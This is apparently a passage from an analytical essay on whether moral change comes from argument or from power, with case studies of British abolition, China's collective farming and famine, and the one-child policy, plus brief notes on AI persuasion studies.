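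AI systems may be more persuasive than a seminar. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people talked to either an AI system or a professional fundraiser and could then give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI was better at getting people to donate. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a conversation with an AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated, so changing what people believe may require different methods from changing what they do.

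Signing a petition or giving up part of £1 is a much smaller sacrifice than changing one's diet. Persuasion also may not correct mistakes. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers told a chatbot to make people who had judged an act leniently judge it more harshly, and vice versa. If the same system can produce lasting changes in both directions, its success is not evidence that people are getting closer to the truth. This is a problem for both Barnett and hopeful philosophers, since moral beliefs could have large effects on the future without much good reasoning behind them.

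### Beings that cannot bargain or retaliate

Reciprocity protects people who can withhold something or retaliate. Suppose Eve can do neither, so she always cooperates. Adam then gets 5 at every meeting by cheating and 3 by cooperating. Cheating loses him nothing later, so no value of δ makes cooperation worthwhile. Binmore accepts the general point, writing that fairness norms that work "are not substitutes for power" but help to determine how power is balanced.

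Hume reached a similar conclusion in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*. He imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak to resist us or to make us feel their resentment. He thought we would have a duty of humanity to treat them gently, but that the rules of justice would not apply to our dealings with them.

Farm animals, small children and people not yet born are in roughly this position, as were the girls whose parents bound their feet. In both explanations of how foot-binding ended, the decisive change was in what adults stood to gain.

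The theory allows for norms that protect the powerless. Neighbours might shun anyone who beats a dog, and anyone who refuses to join in the shunning. By the folk theorem, such a norm can be as stable as any other, but so can a norm of looking away. The dog can't influence which one the neighbours adopt. That depends on whether they feel sympathy, whether cruelty is profitable, and what they believe about dogs.

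Barnett's account is therefore most convincing for dealings between people of roughly equal power, and least convincing for the victims Dai worries about. Mistaken beliefs could do the most damage when their victims can't object. Votes on farm animals show that people will sometimes pay to protect beings who can do nothing for them in return, but only up to a point. Digital minds might be no better off than farm animals, since an AI worker that could refuse to work would have some bargaining power, so its owner would have a reason to build one that couldn't refuse.

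## Moral argument as a cause: how Britain ended its slave trade and slavery

Britain gave up a slave trade it dominated, freed more than 800,000 people and spent decades trying to stop other countries' slave traders. We might not expect this if morality were only a by-product of people's need to get along, because enslaved people in the Caribbean lived thousands of miles from the British voters who ate the sugar they grew. The Victorian historian W. E. H. Lecky, quoted on The Victorian Web, ranked Britain's campaign against slavery "among the three or four perfectly virtuous acts" of nations, but later historians have doubted that virtue was a major cause.

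### From the first petitions to emancipation

The abolition campaign began while Britain's slave trade and sugar colonies were thriving. According to Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), British ships carried 52% of the captives taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar in 1805–06.

In 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, founded a society in London to abolish the slave trade. They targeted the trade rather than slavery itself because they expected slavery to decline once planters could no longer buy new captives. They relied mainly on mass petitions. In 1788, 11,000 people, a fifth of Manchester's population, signed the town's petition. In 1791–92 Parliament received 519 petitions with about 390,000 names, equal to almost 20% of Britain's adult men.

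In 1792, the House of Commons passed a bill to end the slave trade, but the House of Lords shelved it. The French Revolution then made reform look dangerous, and further bills failed until a new government took office in 1806. In 1807, Parliament banned British subjects from trading in slaves and banned planters from importing them.

Planters did not treat the people they already held any better, so in 1823 campaigners began to demand emancipation. The Great Reform Act of 1832 gave many middle-class men the vote. In 1833 Parliament received 5,020 petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of voters. That year it passed an act to end slavery in the colonies. The act made most freed people keep working for their former owners for several years as "apprentices". It also paid the owners £20 million, about 5% of Britain's GDP, but paid nothing to the people they had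 enslaved. Another round of petitions ended apprenticeship in 1838.

Meanwhile, the Royal Navy captured 1,600 slave ships off West Africa and freed 150,000 people between 1808 and 1860, according to The National Archives' *Britain's War Against the Slave Trade*. Traders of other nations still shipped about 2.1 million captives from 1811 to 1850, so the number freed was equivalent to only about 7% of those shipped. The Atlantic trade ended after Brazil enforced a ban in 1850 and Cuba did so in 1867.

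### Whether slavery had stopped paying

The Trinidadian historian Eric Williams gave the best-known economic explanation in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that profits from the slave trade helped pay for Britain's early industry, which then grew until the sugar colonies mattered much less. Newer producers such as Brazil undercut British planters, who depended on protected markets. Manufacturers, who wanted freer trade, came to resent this protection, so the planters lost their allies.

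Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain had acted against its economic interest. Slave-grown sugar was evidently not in decline, which supports his view. World sugar output had reached a record in 1805, and the British West Indies' share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21% in 1803–07. Over the 35 years after the 1807 ban, sugar production in these colonies fell by nearly 25%, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled.

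Kaufmann and Pape call Williams's claim of decline discredited, but other parts of his account have held up better. Figueroa and Fouka cite recent research finding that slaveholding made Britain richer and moved it towards industry, as Williams thought. Conditions also varied between colonies. The historian Katie Donington notes that exhausted soil was hurting older colonies such as Jamaica while British Guiana remained very profitable.

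Williams's defenders can also argue that the colonies' share of British income mattered, rather than whether plantations made money. Radburn argues that trade with India was already eclipsing Caribbean slavery by 1787, but this is hard to reconcile with a West Indian share of trade that peaked some twenty years later. The defenders' argument works better for 1833, when industry was much larger and the sugar colonies were weaker. But the colonies were weaker partly because Parliament had cut off their supply of captives in 1807, so the economic decline that made emancipation easier was to some extent a result of the earlier campaign.

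Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the whole effort cost Britain 1.78% of its national income a year for sixty years.

| Source of loss, 1808–67 | Yearly share of national income |
|---|---|
| The slave trade and supplies for it | 0.55% |
| Exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices | 0.24% |
| Shipping sugar | 0.23% |
| Exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
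| Customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Navy, diplomacy and courts | 0.05% |

The items actually add up to 1.95%, and most of that is lost trade and shipping. The loss was smaller if the ships, money and workers found other uses. Even without lost trade and shipping, the other four items come to 0.46% a year, twice the share of income that rich countries gave in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996. About 5,000 Britons also died in the effort, mostly from disease. The National Archives counts more than 1,500 deaths, but only among naval personnel.

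Defenders of the slave trade worked hard to warn Britons that abolition would be costly. In 1789, 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned for abolition even though they said they expected to lose exports to Africa. Abolitionist leaders were more hopeful, but they were wrong to predict that other countries would soon follow Britain and that free workers would grow sugar as cheaply as slaves.

Britain may have gained indirectly. Radburn points out that the campaign gave Britain a pretext to police the seas and to attack African rulers who refused to sign anti-slavery treaties. But Kaufmann and Pape argue that the West African naval bases had almost no other use until the European scramble for Africa in the 1880s, which nobody could have foreseen in 1807. Empire is therefore a poor explanation for why the campaign started, though it may help explain why later governments were content to continue it.

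### Why disapproval turned into a campaign

According to Kaufmann and Pape, most Britons already thought slavery wrong by the middle of the eighteenth century, and attempts to defend it on principle died out after a court ruling of 1772. The second claim is overstated, since Dumas (2012) describes MPs and planters' committees who went on defending the trade and slavery in Parliament and in print. Still, disapproval was common for decades before anyone organised a campaign.

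The historian Christopher Leslie Brown wrote about this gap in his book *Moral Capital*. In an interview with Asterisk, he says that people rarely act on their moral views and more often find ways to justify what makes them uncomfortable. He compares this to eating meat, which he thinks we know is cruel but do anyway. If he is right, slavery lasted more because people lived comfortably with something they knew was wrong than because they made a moral error, so better philosophy would not obviously have helped.

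Argument did remove some of the excuses for slavery. One old defence was that enslaved Africans had been captured in a just war by captors who spared their lives. In the mid-eighteenth century, critics came to treat this as a convenient fiction. Brown says he now gives such changes in thinking more weight than he did when he wrote the book.

Brown gives most weight to the American Revolution. While Britain's elite was united, nobody powerful gained by raising the subject of slavery. Once the colonies rebelled, American patriots blamed British merchants for slavery and Britons blamed American planters, which turned a private discomfort into a political issue. Brown claims only that the revolution made an antislavery movement possible, not that it caused one.

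The people who took up abolition usually had other motives as well. Quakers first gave up slaveholding to keep their own community pure. Thomas Clarkson, whom Brown considers the movement's most important figure in England, was in his twenties and wanted to make his name. Brown thinks they were sincere all the same, and their other motives didn't make abolition less valuable to enslaved people.

The most powerful of these other reasons was religious. Most of the movement's support came from Dissenters, Protestants such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists who worshipped outside the Church of England. The law barred them from universities and many public offices. They saw the planters, the aristocracy and the Church hierarchy as one corrupt system, and became surer of this when colonial authorities persecuted Dissenting missionaries. Many also believed that God punishes nations for their sins.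 In 1807 the abolitionist James Stephen asked why England was suffering so much from war, and told his readers to "look to Africa and to the West Indies for the sources of [God's] wrath".

Kaufmann and Pape conclude that the campaign owed more to these domestic concerns than to cosmopolitanism, the view that all people have equal worth and that our duties extend beyond our own country. The abolitionists' plans support this conclusion. They hoped to turn freed people into pious Christians and docile workers, and Brown says that none of them really asked enslaved people what they wanted.

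But to fear that God would punish Britain for enslaving Africans, Dissenters must already have thought it a grave wrong. Cosmopolitan belief may therefore have been necessary but not sufficient. If no God was about to punish Britain, then a mistaken belief helped to end a terrible practice, which counts against the view that good outcomes require good reasoning.

Even so, committed abolitionists were never close to a majority in Parliament. Before 1807 there were about thirty in the Commons, whom opponents mocked as the "Saints". Kaufmann and Pape attribute their success to a "saintly logroll". In an ordinary logroll, politicians trade votes on each other's favourite measures. The Saints agreed on nothing except slavery and so had no votes to trade, but politicians who helped them could share in the popularity of their cause. Abolition was also a fairly safe concession for conservatives,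 because most of the damage would fall overseas and reformers at home would gain no new power.

### How industry gave power to abolitionists

About the same share of men signed petitions in 1792 as in 1833, so public opinion can't be the whole reason the first campaign failed and the later one succeeded. Figueroa and Fouka argue that industrialisation had meanwhile made one group of slavery's opponents much more powerful.

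In their model, a group joins the campaign if

v ≥ s + c/d

Here v is how much the group values abolition, s is the income from slavery that it would lose, c is the cost of campaigning, and d is how much its support raises the chance of success. The formula follows because joining raises the chance of gaining v − s by d, so joining is worth d(v − s), which must be at least c.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that manufacturers value abolition at 6, would lose 1 from it, and would have to give up 1 to campaign. While they are poor, their support raises the chance of success by only 0.1. They would join only if they valued abolition at 11 or more, so they stay out. When they grow rich enough to raise the chance by 0.25, the threshold falls to 5 and they join, although their values haven't changed. Each group that joins also reduces what the next must give up to campaign. Suppose shopkeepers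 also value abolition at 6, have no income from slavery, and would add 0.1 to the chance of success. They stay out if they must give up 1 to campaign, but join if they must give up only 0.5. A planter who also values abolition at 6 but would lose 20 from it never joins.

To test this, Figueroa and Fouka matched 12,124 anti-slavery petitions from 1788 to 1833 to 9,134 parishes in England and Wales. Nobody recorded each parish's industry year by year, so they used two substitutes. One was how much of a parish lay over coal, multiplied by national coal consumption each year. The other was the number of water mills it had in the fifteenth century, multiplied by national industrial output. Both measures rise fastest in places suited to industry, for reasons unrelated to opinions about slavery in 1800.

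Over the period, petitions grew about 19% more in parishes with the most coal than in those with none, and 21% more in parishes with ten old mills than in those with none. The link weakened but remained after the researchers allowed for location, terrain, Quaker meeting houses and other differences. Old mills might have been built in places that were already rich, so the researchers also used river flow and slope to predict where mills would have stood. This gave an estimate more than ten times as large, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

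Industrial parishes also sent more petitions for parliamentary reform and Catholic rights, but not more petitions in favour of slavery. This suggests that industry did more than increase petitioning in general by crowding people into towns. But the number of petitions reflects organisation as well as opinion. *A microhistory of British anti-slavery petitioning* (Huzzey 2019) shows how local leaders in Plymouth raised petitions through a growing number of religious, political and commercial bodies. Of two parishes with the same views, the one with fewer such bodies would have sent fewer petitions.

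One surviving petition, which 2,348 people in Manchester signed in 1806, gives some idea of who was leading. The signatories whose occupations are known included 43 manufacturers and 42 textile workers, although the town had far more workers than factory owners. The manufacturers also tended to sign earlier, perhaps because they were keener or because organisers wanted impressive names at the top.

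The researchers then examined the Parliament that ended slavery. They counted an MP as anti-slavery if he voted at least once for a shorter apprenticeship or low compensation. The table shows each group's ties to slave ownership and how its votes differed after allowing for party, religion, education and constituency.

| Group of MPs | Share with ties to slave ownership | Difference in chance of an anti-slavery vote |
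|---|---|---|
| Industrialists | 4% | 27 points higher |
| Nobility | 7% | About 10 points lower |
| Gentry | 15% | About 1 point lower |
| Merchants | 30% | About 2 points lower |

Slave owners were 21 percentage points less likely to vote against slavery, so financial interest clearly mattered. If nothing else had mattered, we would expect nobles to have supported abolition more than merchants, who had far more to lose. Nobles appear to have supported it less, though the difference is not statistically significant.

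Figueroa and Fouka looked for the missing factor in 7,798 parliamentary speeches. They counted words about harm and fairness, which they call universalist, and subtracted the number of words about loyalty and authority, which they call communal. Industrialists used more universalist language than other MPs, even outside debates on slavery, and nobles used less. Slave owners were no less universalist than average, which counts against the idea that people's values simply follow their income.

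These results are the weakest part of the study. Only 25 MPs were industrialists, and one of them had ties to slave ownership. When the researchers compared speeches within the same debate, the difference in industrialists' language halved and was no longer statistically significant. MPs who were Dissenters did not use more universalist words, although Dissenters had led the movement, so the word count may not capture the values that mattered. The votes are also ambiguous because they concerned the terms of emancipation, so a manufacturer who only resented paying planters out of his taxes would have voted the same way as one who hated slavery.

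The researchers ruled out several other motives. Neither MPs' views on free trade nor the number of petitions from their constituencies predicted their votes. Industrialists were no more likely than others to have promised abolition before the election, when a pledge could win votes. William Cobbett, a radical who strongly opposed the abolitionists, pledged abolition when he stood in Manchester.

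The study makes a good case that industry strengthened people who were likely to oppose colonial slavery, and a weaker one that they opposed it out of principle. These manufacturers had given up little for their principles. Many tolerated harsh conditions in their own factories, and British mills kept spinning cotton from American slave plantations until the 1860s. In 1806 the only industrialist MP to speak for keeping the slave trade was Sir Robert Peel, a cotton-spinner who thought his industry needed it.

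### Paying for patrols and for sugar

After Britain freed its own slaves, abolitionists had to decide how much to spend on stopping slavery elsewhere. At their peak around 1850, patrols against slave ships employed over 14% of the navy's fleet, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), which reports research by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan. Gwee and Tan found that the patrols were at best modestly successful in reducing the trade. Brazil's 1850 law against the trade reduced it much more, though Britain helped bring the law about by seizing Brazilian slave ships.

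Some MPs wanted to end the patrols and forced votes on it. Gwee and Tan found that ideology was the main influence on how members voted, and that principled opposition to the slave trade kept the patrols going. Kaufmann and Pape put more weight on elections. Dissenters made up about 21% of voters after 1832, and the gap between the main parties was usually smaller than that, so governments found it safest to give Dissenters what they wanted. Both accounts may be right, since an MP who voted for the patrols only to keep his seat was still responding to his voters' moral conviction.

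Sugar was a harder test because everyone bought it. Britain taxed foreign sugar, most of it slave-grown, more heavily than sugar from its own colonies. Between 1835 and 1846 this cost consumers at least £5 million a year, more than 1% of national income, and in total more than twice what the slave owners had received in compensation. In 1841 the government proposed to remove the difference in tax. Abolitionists objected that this would increase the demand for slaves in Cuba and Brazil, and the government fell.

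In 1846, after a popular campaign for cheaper food, Parliament equalised the duties on colonial and foreign sugar. Sugar production in Brazil and Cuba grew quickly, and by the late 1840s ships were carrying more than 78,000 captives a year from West Africa, nearly as many as at the trade's peak in the 1780s. British voters were paying the navy to stop a trade that their sugar purchases encouraged. Like the Americans who buy caged eggs and vote to ban them, they would pay only so much for a moral cause, and eleven years of expensive sugar was more than they would accept.

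### The part played by revolts

Unlike farm animals, enslaved people could rebel. Ward (2022), in *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817–32*, calls the Jamaican uprising of 1831–32 the immediate cause of Parliament's vote to end colonial slavery. Leon-Ablan (2024), in *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire*, finds statistical evidence that MPs whose constituencies were more affected by Caribbean revolts were more likely to support abolition.

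Revolts worked partly by raising the cost of slavery. Gelien Matthews, another of the historians writing with Walvin and Radburn, quotes the abolitionist MP Thomas Fowell Buxton, who told Parliament in 1823 that only justice could make the West Indies secure. Revolts also changed how Britons saw the planters. After the Jamaican revolt, planters' militias killed hundreds of black people and burned Baptist and Methodist churches. This outraged Dissenters in Britain, many of whom would soon gain the vote.

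An uprising could also set the cause back. According to Blackburn's *Gunboat Abolitionism*, the revolt that began in 1791 in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, helped stall reform in Britain and persuaded William Wilberforce to stop pressing for it in Parliament. Blackburn adds that by 1804 the rebels had defeated Napoleon, which made them Britain's allies in practice. Whether a revolt helped the cause seems to have depended on who Britain's enemies were and who held power in London.

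The effects of the revolts are also hard to separate from those of moral argument. Some historians think that the burst of campaigning in Britain in 1830–31 set off the Jamaican uprising. Others blame worsening conditions, citing records that show deaths exceeding births by a growing margin. Ward objects, in a summary for the Economic History Society, that this trend partly reflects changes in the make-up of the population after the slave trade closed. If the campaign did encourage the revolt, and the revolt moved Parliament, then argument and force worked together, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

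### Whether abolition was inevitable

In *What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill argues that abolition might never have happened. This matters to longtermists, who consider improving the distant future a moral priority, because it suggests that a small group can permanently change what the world accepts. In *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, Wyman-McCarthy discusses abolition as a model for longtermists and writes that most eighteenth-century Britons who thought about the slave trade at all would have considered it impossible to change.

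Brown broadly agrees with MacAskill. He told Asterisk that slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century despite mechanisation, and that no country abolished it without Britain's example or pressure. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that direct British efforts account for about 80% of the eventual reduction in the Atlantic slave trade. Because the abolitionist movement had won over the government of the strongest naval power, it could impose its values on countries it had never persuaded.

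Brown's claim about other countries is too strong. France's revolutionary government abolished slavery in the 1790s, some forty years before Britain did, and the people of Saint-Domingue freed themselves by force. Brown also thinks Massachusetts might well have outlawed slaveholding even without the American Revolution. Walvin describes how people in Britain were also turning against other forms of cruelty, including brutal punishments, the abuse of apprentices and blood sports, which suggests that someone would have campaigned against slavery even without Clarkson. But that campaign might not have succeeded, or its success might not have lasted. Napoleon restored French slavery in 1802, and France did not abolish it again until 1848.

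Brown doubts that historians can say how the nineteenth century would have gone otherwise. The dispute is partly about timing. Even if slavery was bound to end eventually, freeing 800,000 people thirty years early would have spared them and their children a total of roughly 24 million years of enslavement.

The American South gives the best reason to doubt that economic growth alone would have ended slavery. Manchester's cotton mills enriched both their owners and the Southern planters who supplied them. In Britain, growth gave power to people who disliked slavery and had little to lose from ending it, but in the United States it gave power to slaveholders, and it took a civil war to defeat them.

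## Mistaken theories that states acted on: collective farming and the one-child policy

The leaders of Communist China could act on an idea within a year or two, whereas British abolitionists had to campaign for half a century before they succeeded. Twice, with collective farming and the one-child policy, those leaders reorganised the lives of hundreds of millions of people around a theory that was badly wrong. The two cases give some idea of how much a mistaken belief can change a society, and for how long.

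### A famine where the food grew

During the 1950s the Chinese government merged family farms into collectives. It banned private trade in land and grain, stored each harvest in communal depots and fed villagers in communal kitchens. Farm workers no longer earned more by working harder. The Great Leap Forward, a 1958–61 campaign to industrialise quickly, also moved workers and land away from growing grain.

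China's famine of 1959–61 killed more people than any other in history. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites estimates ranging from 16.5 million to 45 million deaths. Grain output per person fell by 15% in 1959, and the state took a larger share of it than the year before. But the economists calculate that the countryside still kept enough to feed itself, about 2,329 calories per person a day. They estimate that people needed an average of 1,871 for heavy work and healthy growth, and at most 804 to stay alive. So millions could have starved only if some places had far less than the average.

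Death rates were higher in the regions that grew more food per person, but only in the famine years. The economists attribute this to the way the state collected grain. It set each region's quota in advance, based on past harvests, and tried to leave villagers everywhere with just enough to keep working. Productive regions therefore owed a larger share of their crop, and officials could not easily lower a quota when the harvest was poor.

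Suppose planners expect a fertile region to grow 500 kg of grain per person and a poor one to grow 300 kg (the numbers are invented). They want to leave everyone 250 kg, but both harvests are 20% smaller than expected.

| Grain per person | Fertile region | Poor region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 500 kg | 300 kg |
| Quota | 250 kg | 50 kg |
| Actual harvest | 400 kg | 240 kg |
| Left to eat | 150 kg | 190 kg |

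The fertile region still grows much more, but its people have less to eat. Meng and colleagues estimate that this rule explains 32–43% of the deaths. They cite another study that attributes about 16% to political radicalism, which led some provinces to hand over more grain. The deaths are hard to divide among causes that acted together. For example, a rigid quota would have killed fewer people if villagers had been free to store grain or to leave.

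### Which kinds of error caused it

Some of the mistakes were factual rather than philosophical. Officials overstated harvests, and the government expected farming to do well without rewarding individual effort. Weighing the grain would have shown that both the reports and the expectation were wrong.

The leaders also had to decide how sure to be of a new theory before staking everyone's food on it, a question about rational choice that is closer to philosophy. They acted as if they could hardly be wrong. The state banned private grain stores and stopped peasants from moving away, so villagers had almost nothing to fall back on when a communal kitchen ran out of food.

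The leaders' treatment of peasants was a moral error. The state kept exporting grain to pay for industrial equipment, and it seldom cut city rations below subsistence. It began to respond systematically to the famine only in the summer of 1960, after a large proportion of the victims had died. It did not send large amounts of grain to the countryside until 1961, when it used up 30 million tons of reserves.

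Dai worries about moral, philosophical and strategic errors, which do not include ordinary factual mistakes. The famine is therefore weaker support for Dai's view than one might expect from the number of deaths, because accurate harvest figures might have saved millions even if nobody's moral views had improved. But the leaders' values probably made accurate figures harder to get. The state ran harsh campaigns against hiding grain, so a village that reported a shortage could look as if it was hoarding.

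### The return to family farms

The government gave up the most extreme policies within about two years. Households could store and cook their own food again, and the state's share of the harvest fell from almost 30% in 1960 to about 10% by 1965. China has had no famine since. But the government limited reports of the disaster and blamed bad weather and corrupt local officials. This helped protect collective farming from criticism, and the collectives lasted another two decades.

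Family farming returned after Mao Zedong, China's leader since 1949, died in 1976. Households could now profit from whatever they grew beyond what they owed the state. According to *Measuring the Effects of Decollectivization on China's Agricultural Growth*, the share of village production teams that had switched to household farming rose from about 1% at the end of 1979 to 98% at the end of 1983.

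By comparing provinces over time, the economist Justin Lin estimated in *Rural Reforms and Agricultural Growth in China* (1992) that the end of collective farming accounted for about half of the growth in farm output between 1978 and 1984. The state also paid more for crops, which encouraged farmers to use more inputs such as labour and fertiliser. Other market reforms had very little effect. Economists who also allowed for advances in agricultural research found a smaller but still significant effect from the reforms.

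The economic incentive to farm privately existed all along but could have little effect while the state forbade it. Barnett could fairly point out how quickly farmers responded once they could gain from their own work, but they would presumably have responded in much the same way in 1965 had the state allowed it.

### A missile scientist's model of population

In September 1980, while they were breaking up the collectives, China's new leaders announced nationally that couples should have only one child.

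The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traces the one-child policy to Song Jian, a leading missile scientist. She explains in UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010) that Mao's government had all but destroyed sociology and demography but let most defence scientists go on working. Song had trained in the Soviet Union and specialised in cybernetics, the control of machine systems. According to an essay in Law & Liberty, he met Dutch researchers at a 1978 conference in Helsinki who were applying similar methods to population.

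*Missile Science, Population Science* (Greenhalgh 2005) describes how Song reworked ideas from the Club of Rome, whose 1972 report *The Limits to Growth* had warned that the world could not sustain continued growth. Song then persuaded China's leaders that limiting nearly every couple to one child was the only solution. His computer projections "wowed" the audience at important meetings, according to the radio programme Marketplace (2010).

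Control theory is the mathematics of steering a system towards a target by adjusting some input. For a population, the obvious input is the number of children each woman has. About 2.1 children per woman keep a population level in the long run, so if each woman has n children, each generation is roughly n ÷ 2.1 times the size of the one before. With three children per woman, each generation is 43% larger than the last, and generation size nearly triples after three generations. With one child per woman, it shrinks by almost 90% over the same period.

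China had about a billion people. Song's group claimed that the best population for the country a century later would be 700 million or less, and that China could reach it only if women had, on average, closer to one child than two.

The arithmetic of such projections is sound, but they don't show how likely births are to fall without compulsion, and underestimating that likelihood was a factual error. The target of 700 million raised a philosophical question, because the best size for a population depends partly on how to weigh the welfare of existing people against the lives of people who might never be born. Philosophers don't agree on how to do this, but Song's group presented its answer as a scientific result. A model that treats births only as an input also leaves out the harm to women when a government forces births down, and ignoring that harm was a moral error.

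Other scholars dispute Song's importance. According to Wikipedia's *One-child policy*, they include Liang Zhongtang, a demographer who witnessed some of the discussions, and Wang Feng and colleagues, who argue that the idea came from Party leaders. The dates partly support them, because the leaders were already considering a one-child limit in 1978 and Song's projections gave them a scientific rationale only after 1979. Song may have made the strictest option look unavoidable without being the first to suggest it.

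### How many births the policy prevented

*Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) argues that the policy did much less to reduce births than most people believe. Fertility had already fallen from nearly six children per woman in 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 by the end of the decade. That was at least 70% of the decline between 1970 and when the paper was written.

They attribute the earlier fall mainly to a campaign called "later, longer, fewer", which required later marriage, at least four years between births, and no more than two children in cities or three in the countryside. Local workers kept records of women's menstrual cycles and harassed women with unauthorised pregnancies to make them have abortions. China had therefore been coercing parents for most of a decade before Song's projections, which at most helped to tighten an existing policy.

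As China tightened the one-child policy, it carried out 20.7 million sterilisations and 14.4 million abortions in 1983 alone. Fertility still went up and down for most of the 1980s, and began to fall steadily again only towards the end of the decade. Whyte and colleagues attribute most of that later fall to rising incomes, education and the growth of cities.

Chinese officials have claimed that the one-child policy prevented 400 million births. The claim grew out of a study that drew a straight line through China's birth rates from 1950 to 1970 and extended it. The line implied 28.4 births per thousand people in 1998. Sixteen countries that had birth rates similar to China's in 1970, but no compulsory limits, averaged 22.0 in 1998. The study also counted from 1970, so its total of 338 million prevented births included those that the earlier campaign had prevented.

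Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng (2019), in *Assessing the impact of the "one-child policy" in China*, compared China with a "synthetic China", a weighted average of other countries that resembled it before each policy began. They estimated that the 1970s birth-control campaign had reduced China's population by about 85 million by the end of that decade, but found no statistically significant effect from the one-child policy that followed.

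Goodkind (2019), in a *Formal comment* on the study, objects that South Korea makes up three-quarters of the comparison for the one-child period, although its economy and birth rate were changing exceptionally fast. He also thinks births would have rebounded without the one-child limit, because many couples had postponed having children they wanted. The end of collective farming had also made pregnancies harder for officials to monitor and left parents more dependent on their children in old age. Based partly on Taiwan's experience, he suggests fertility might have returned to about four children per woman.

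Some rebound is plausible, because young adults rushed to marry when the government relaxed its rules on marriage age around 1980. A rise from 2.8 to 4.0 would have been almost unprecedented, but so was the preceding fall. The state inflicted enormous suffering for almost no demographic effect if Gietel-Basten and colleagues are right, but if Goodkind is right, it prevented many births, including many that parents wanted.

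### From penalties to subsidies

The one-child policy ended on 1 January 2016, when the government began allowing every couple two children. It raised the limit to three in 2021. *The End of China's One-Child Policy* (Wang, Gu and Cai, 2016) argues that the policy should have ended at least a decade earlier. The United Nations estimates that China's fertility rate was 1.00 births per woman in 2023, less than half the level that keeps a population steady.

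The state now pays parents for children it might once have penalised them for having. Xinhua's *China fosters birth-friendly environment with better services* (2026) reports that in 2025 the state introduced a subsidy of 3,600 yuan (about $530) a year for each child under three and began waiving fees for the last year of kindergarten. By July 2026 it had paid that year's subsidy for 25.16 million children, according to People's Daily Online's *China distributes childcare subsidies to over 25 million babies in 2026* (2026). If each child received the full amount, the subsidy would cost about 91 billion yuan ($13 billion) a year. In September, health officials promised more childcare near parents' homes and workplaces.

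Earlier incentives did little to raise fertility, and one reason may be that the policy changed what people want. Chen and Gietel-Basten (2025), in *Only Children and Low Family Size Ideals*, studied city residents born shortly before and after 1980. At that date, the chance of being an only child jumped by 15.5 percentage points, while the number of children people said they would ideally have fell by 0.099. If the whole fall came from people whom the policy had made only children, growing up without siblings reduced their ideal by

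0.099 ÷ 0.155 ≈ 0.64 children.

This calculation assumes that nothing else changed suddenly for people born in 1980. It also measures how many children people want rather than how many they have. Fertility is also very low elsewhere in East Asia, where governments relied on voluntary programmes, so most of China's decline would probably have happened anyway.

### How long the errors lasted

| | Collective farming | One-child policy |
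|---|---|---|
| Duration | About 25 years, with the most extreme phase lasting about 3 | 35 years, with the strictest phase lasting about 5 |
| Main harm | 16.5–45 million deaths, then years of poor harvests for the work done | Sterilisations and abortions on a vast scale, many under compulsion, with about 35 million in 1983 alone |
| What ended it | Famine ended the extreme phase, and new leaders seeking growth ended the rest | Rural resistance led to exemptions, and worries about ageing helped end the policy |
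| What nobody can undo | The deaths | Forced operations, an older population, a skewed sex ratio, and the loss to parents whose only child died |

One reason the one-child policy lasted longer is that its harm took longer to appear. Collective farming could cause a failed harvest and obvious hunger within a year, but a fall in births in 1980 would not shrink the workforce until about 2000. Officials could also miss out on promotion for failing to meet their birth targets, even if the local economy did well, so they had a strong reason to enforce the policy and little reason to ask whether it was needed.

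In 1984 Liang persuaded the leadership to try a two-child limit in Yicheng, a county in northern China, according to another Marketplace report (2010). The leaders could compare Yicheng with the rest of the country for some thirty years before they changed the national rule.

Quick feedback from the famine was not enough to end collective farming, because the leaders could blame the famine on something else, voters could not replace them, and richer neighbours did not force a rapid change. The outcome still gives Barnett some support, since both policies eventually ended and neither lasted as long as a human lifetime. But collective farming continued for two decades after the famine and ended only a few years after Mao died. If Mao, its most powerful defender, had not aged, it might have lasted much longer, which is the kind of persistence people fear when they worry about lock-in.

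### Whether rulers' interests explain both policies

A sceptic might argue that these policies were not mistakes from the rulers' point of view. Lin's *Agricultural Development and Reform in China* links collective farming and the state's monopoly on buying grain to the government's strategy of building heavy industry. A ruler who needs grain for factory workers and exports may prefer a smaller harvest that is easier to seize. For example, taking 30% of a 100-ton harvest gives the ruler 30 tons, while taking 15% of a 130-ton harvest gives only 19.5. Provincial leaders could also advance their careers by sending more grain to the central government.

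Interests also help explain the one-child policy. Deng Xiaoping, who came to power after Mao, wanted to raise living standards to secure his legitimacy, and slower population growth seemed a quick way to raise income per person. The Heritage Foundation's *An Economic and Humanitarian Case for Pressing China* quotes Wang Feng as saying that Mao's successors associated political legitimacy with birth control.

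This explains why the leaders wanted grain and growth, but not why they expected these policies to provide them. The famine mainly killed rural people, who were the regime's base of support, and turned China from a grain exporter into an importer. From 1965 the state took no more than 19% of the harvest in any year, but it kept the collectives until the early 1980s, so a wish to seize grain can't be the whole reason for them. The leaders who then gave farming back to families also wanted growth, and the biggest change was in their view of how to achieve it.

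Mistaken beliefs seem to have mattered for the one-child policy too. Whyte and colleagues cite research from 1985 showing that China could have brought fertility close to replacement level with a two-child limit and longer gaps between births. If leaders had known and believed this, they could have slowed population growth with much less conflict in the villages. Officials' interests are a more convincing explanation of why the policy lasted, since their careers depended on enforcing it.

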